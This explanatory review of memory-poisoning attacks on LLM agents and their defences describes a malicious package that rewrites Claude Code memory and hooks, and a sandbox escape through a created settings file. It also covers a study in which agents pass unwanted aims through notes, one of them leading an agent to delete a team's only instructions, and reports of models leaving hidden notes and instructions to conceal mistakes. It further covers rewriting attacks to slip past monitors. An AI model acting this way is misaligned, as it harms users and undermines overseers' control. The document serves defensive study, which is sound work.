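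Agents need to save and retrieve memories freely to do well on long tasks, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that this also gives attackers more opportunities.

### A malicious package in Claude Code

Cisco demonstrated a more direct attack on Claude Code. A user asks the agent to set up a repository and agrees when it offers to install the required packages. A malicious package then runs a script that makes three changes, all of which survive a reboot. The script overwrites the memory files of every project on the machine. It changes the agent's global settings so that a *hook*, a command that runs automatically, adds text to the context before every prompt. It also changes the user's command-line settings to turn memory back on if the user has disabled it.

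In the demonstration, Cisco's researchers asked the poisoned agent where to store an API key. It recommended a source file that the user would share with colleagues, and it gave no warning. The tested version of Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into the system prompt, the instructions that shape how the model treats everything else.

Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, including scripts that run under it, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This is partly reasonable, since such a script could steal files without involving the agent. But poisoned memory lets the attacker keep influencing the user's code, and a scanner looking for malicious programs may overlook a sentence of bad advice. Anthropic's position also leaves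 scripts free to change hooks and settings. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, by a co-lead of the security organisation's guidance on memory poisoning, argues that these deserve the same scrutiny as credentials.

Another flaw let malicious code escape Claude Code's sandbox, a boundary that Anthropic did intend to protect. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) explains that the sandbox failed to protect a settings file if the file did not exist at startup. Malicious code inside the sandbox could create the file and add a hook, which would run outside the sandbox with the host machine's privileges at the next launch. Anthropic has fixed this flaw too.

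### Other leftovers

Clearing an agent's memory does not remove what an attacker has left elsewhere in a long-lived environment.

| Left behind | How it can act later | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed settings | The agent loads them at the next launch | Restore a trusted copy |
| Background program | It keeps running or restarts on a schedule | Stop it and delete whatever restarts it |
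| Installed package | It runs when later code uses it | Rebuild the environment from trusted packages |
| Stored credential | It gives access until it expires | Revoke it at the provider |
| File or cached result | A later task treats it as genuine | Recreate it from the original source |

*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) examines such leftovers in agents that use *skills*, reusable packages of instructions and code. A file left by one skill can give instructions to another, carry data past a boundary, or supply false evidence for a decision. The paper's benchmark contains 270 such attacks.

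Starting a new conversation does not stop the attack if the new conversation can read the same files. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026) therefore recommends that sandboxes for sensitive tasks restrict every channel that persists between sessions, including memory and shared folders. Deleting a disposable sandbox removes only the data stored inside it.

### When the agent itself is the source

An agent can also save its own mistake to memory and act on it later. In an example from *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a supplier's document gives payment details that are valid until 30 June. The agent saves the details without the expiry date, and on 13 July it pays into an obsolete account. An attacker wrote the document in this example, but the agent could make the same mistake with a genuine one.

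An unwanted aim is a different problem, because the agent might store it deliberately. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, using 11 models and 20 scenarios. In each scenario, one agent's prompt gave it an unwanted aim that it lacked the means to act on. A second agent had a neutral prompt, an unrelated task and the first agent's memory.

In one scenario, the first agent believed that a folder of documentation was dangerous but had no permission to delete files, so it left a note. The second agent had permission to delete files because its task was to save code changes. It read the note and deleted the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

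| First agent's prompt | Runs in which the second agent carried out the aim |
|---|---|
| States the aim explicitly | 58% |
| Describes only the agent's values | 18% |
| Neutral | 0% |

These rates cover ten models and exclude Claude Fable 5, because the provider's safety filters blocked most of its tests. The researchers used an automated search to find prompts that produced the behaviour, and some of the explicit prompts suggested passing the aim on. The experiment therefore shows that an aim can pass through memory to an agent that did not start with it, but not how often agents develop such aims.

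Some notes still worked after 100 unrelated sessions. In other cases, a later agent recognised the problem. One added a warning that the memory contained a malicious instruction, and the agents that came after it stopped following the note.

Some evidence also comes from real systems. Das and colleagues cite an early version of Claude that left hidden notes for future copies of itself. They also cite OpenAI models that wrote unauthorised instructions, including instructions to conceal mistakes, into the summaries that replace long conversations. The UK AI Security Institute reported that unwanted goals survived such summaries during a cybersecurity test. These reports show that this sometimes happens, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

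### Reviewing memories before saving them

The most obvious defence is to check each memory before storing it. This can catch an instruction, but a false statement may look exactly like a true one. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) gives an example in which a user has 20 music playlists, but a false memory gives the number as 15.

Karunanidhi added 360 false memories to a standard test of agent memory, where they made up 1.2% of the contents. The agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. A screening system that caught 83% of hidden instructions in other tests blocked none of the 360. Karunanidhi's company develops this memory software, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failure.

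Das and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 review the notes in their experiment, which reduced successful transfers from 58% to 27% of runs. The review worked better for plainly harmful aims (48% to 14%) than for subtler ones (68% to 40%), because agents could present the subtler aims as ordinary lessons or policies. Disabling the memory tool had a larger effect, reducing the success rate from 71% to 11% in one set of cases. Some transfers still succeeded because some agents wrote their notes to ordinary files instead.

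Telling the assistant not to save memories from outside documents can also work, but not for every model. Pulipaka and colleagues' best-tuned warning cut Kimi K2.6's storage of false conversational memories from 95% to 6%, but storage rose to 65% once they adapted the attack to the warning. The same warning kept storage at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even against the adapted attack.

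### Recording where a memory came from

A memory's source, or *provenance*, gives the system information that its text does not. Karunanidhi's software scores memories by their similarity to the current question and deducts points if they came from an untrusted source, such as a web page. An untrusted memory then outranks a trusted one if

$$w\,(s_u - s_t) > d$$

where $s_u$ and $s_t$ are the similarities of the untrusted and trusted memories, $w$ is the weight given to similarity, and $d$ is the deduction. The untrusted memory therefore needs a lead in similarity of more than $d/w$. With the original settings this was 0.175, and false memories worded like the question gained 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect.

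Karunanidhi then raised the deduction to 0.245, with a similarity weight of 0.45. The necessary lead became about 0.54, which neither the false memories nor useful web pages could reach. Accuracy rose from 32% to 70% when the untrusted material was mostly harmless but not needed for the answers, and fell to 4% when the answers came from untrusted sources. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited number of places for untrusted memories, but has not built this.

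The label also has to be kept when an agent rewrites the content. If an agent summarises a web page and the system records the summary as the agent's own work, any false claim from the page becomes trusted. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes that a memory should never be trusted more than its source, and that anything derived from the memory should inherit this limit.

A memory store can also attribute each claim to its source instead of recording it as fact, for example "the website says the user prefers this supplier" rather than "the user prefers this supplier". In *Ground Truth First* (2026), an agent with such a store never asserted the planted falsehoods in 42 trials, though these used only 14 different questions.

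Neither method works well when the agent itself has an unwanted aim. In the experiment by Das and colleagues, a trusted agent wrote the notes during an authorised session, so an accurate record of their source would have marked them as trustworthy.

### Separate stores and expiry dates

The MINJA paper recommends isolating memories, which would stop one user's false records from reaching another but would not protect a user who opens a malicious document. Separate stores for different kinds of task would limit the damage further. Yang and colleagues found that, in four of the five memory systems, poisoned memories from one area of work affected tasks in another, although less often than tasks in the same area. However, separate stores would also prevent an agent from using what it learned in one kind of task to help with another.

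An expiry date would have prevented the late payment to the old account, if the system had stored one. Expiry dates are less useful when later sessions have copied the memory, because each copy may get a new date.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) tests a more selective method, which weakens suspect memories and later restores those that prove harmless. Without the restoring step, a medical-records agent was 67% accurate, compared with 85% at the best setting. A second agent was 38% accurate without that step, compared with 61% at the best setting, and one measure of the attack's success against it returned to 100%.

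### Cleaning up after an attack

Suppose an agent saves a false bank account for a supplier on 30 May. On 2 June it includes the account in a summary of all suppliers, and on 5 June it uses the summary to create a payment template in a shared folder. The company discovers the problem on 10 June.

| Repair | What may still be wrong | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the entry of 30 May | The summary and the template | Nothing else |
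| Restore the memory from 1 June | The original entry and the template | Everything learned since 1 June |
| Restore the memory from 29 May | The template | Everything learned since 29 May |
| Restore from 29 May and replace the template | Any other files based on the summary | Everything learned since 29 May |

Rollback thus works only if the company knows a time when the memory was clean. A false memory can go unused for weeks, and by then every recent backup may contain it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists other places where traces may remain, including conversation logs, search indexes, shared stores and lessons the agent has drawn. A system can trace what the agent derived from the bad entry, but *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a rollback covers only the derived items that somebody has found.

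Yang and colleagues found that copies can be common. In 37 to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved the tuned poison, depending on the memory system, at least some of it came from an entry that the agent had written or changed after the original attack. Deleting only the original entry then would have left the poison in the others.

Deletion can work well if it comes early. In *MemPoison* (2026), removing a poisoned entry and repeating the search restored clean behaviour in over 90% of cases at three levels of difficulty. The entry had already been identified, and the agent presumably had little opportunity to build on it.

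Provenance also helps when nobody knows which entries are bad. *memorywire* (2026), a paper proposing a common format for memory systems, compared seven ways of cleaning a store that contained 30 poisoned entries. Its score combines how much poison a method removes, how many good memories it keeps and whether the poison returns. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1. But no automatic method could remove a harmful instruction from a genuine memory without destroying the memory, so the system sets such entries aside for a person to review.

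Agents often delete too much when they repair their own poisoned memories. Chen and colleagues tested such repairs in 24 combinations of model, harness and memory system. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the poison in 86% of cases, but did so without losing necessary memories in only 56%. Results varied widely by harness. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, the agent fully succeeded in 93% of cases in the OpenClaw harness and 24% in Hermes.

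### Why a monitor may need memory

Removing memory from the monitor that watches an agent can also help an attacker. Suppose an agent lists files in one session, reads a configuration file in the next, summarises the credentials in a third and sends a "report" to an outside address in a fourth. Each request might pass as routine work, so a monitor that forgets the earlier sessions could miss the theft.

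Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared three monitors on 26 attacks spread over many sessions. One judged each session separately, another read the full log, and the third kept up to 50 of the most suspicious messages. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another model then took the requests that the first monitor had flagged and rewrote them to look like authorised work.

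| Monitor | Detected, original | Detected, rewritten | False alarms on 14 difficult harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 |
| Selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 |

The rewriting targeted the first monitor, so its decline is unsurprising. Monitoring the full log worked no better, even though the log fitted easily into the model's context. The many harmless messages probably obscured the attack. The test is small and comes from a security company that works on this kind of monitoring.

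A monitor with memory also gives an attacker something new to poison. Azarafrooz warns that fragments which look harmless in separate sessions can form a prompt injection against the monitor when it reads the full log.
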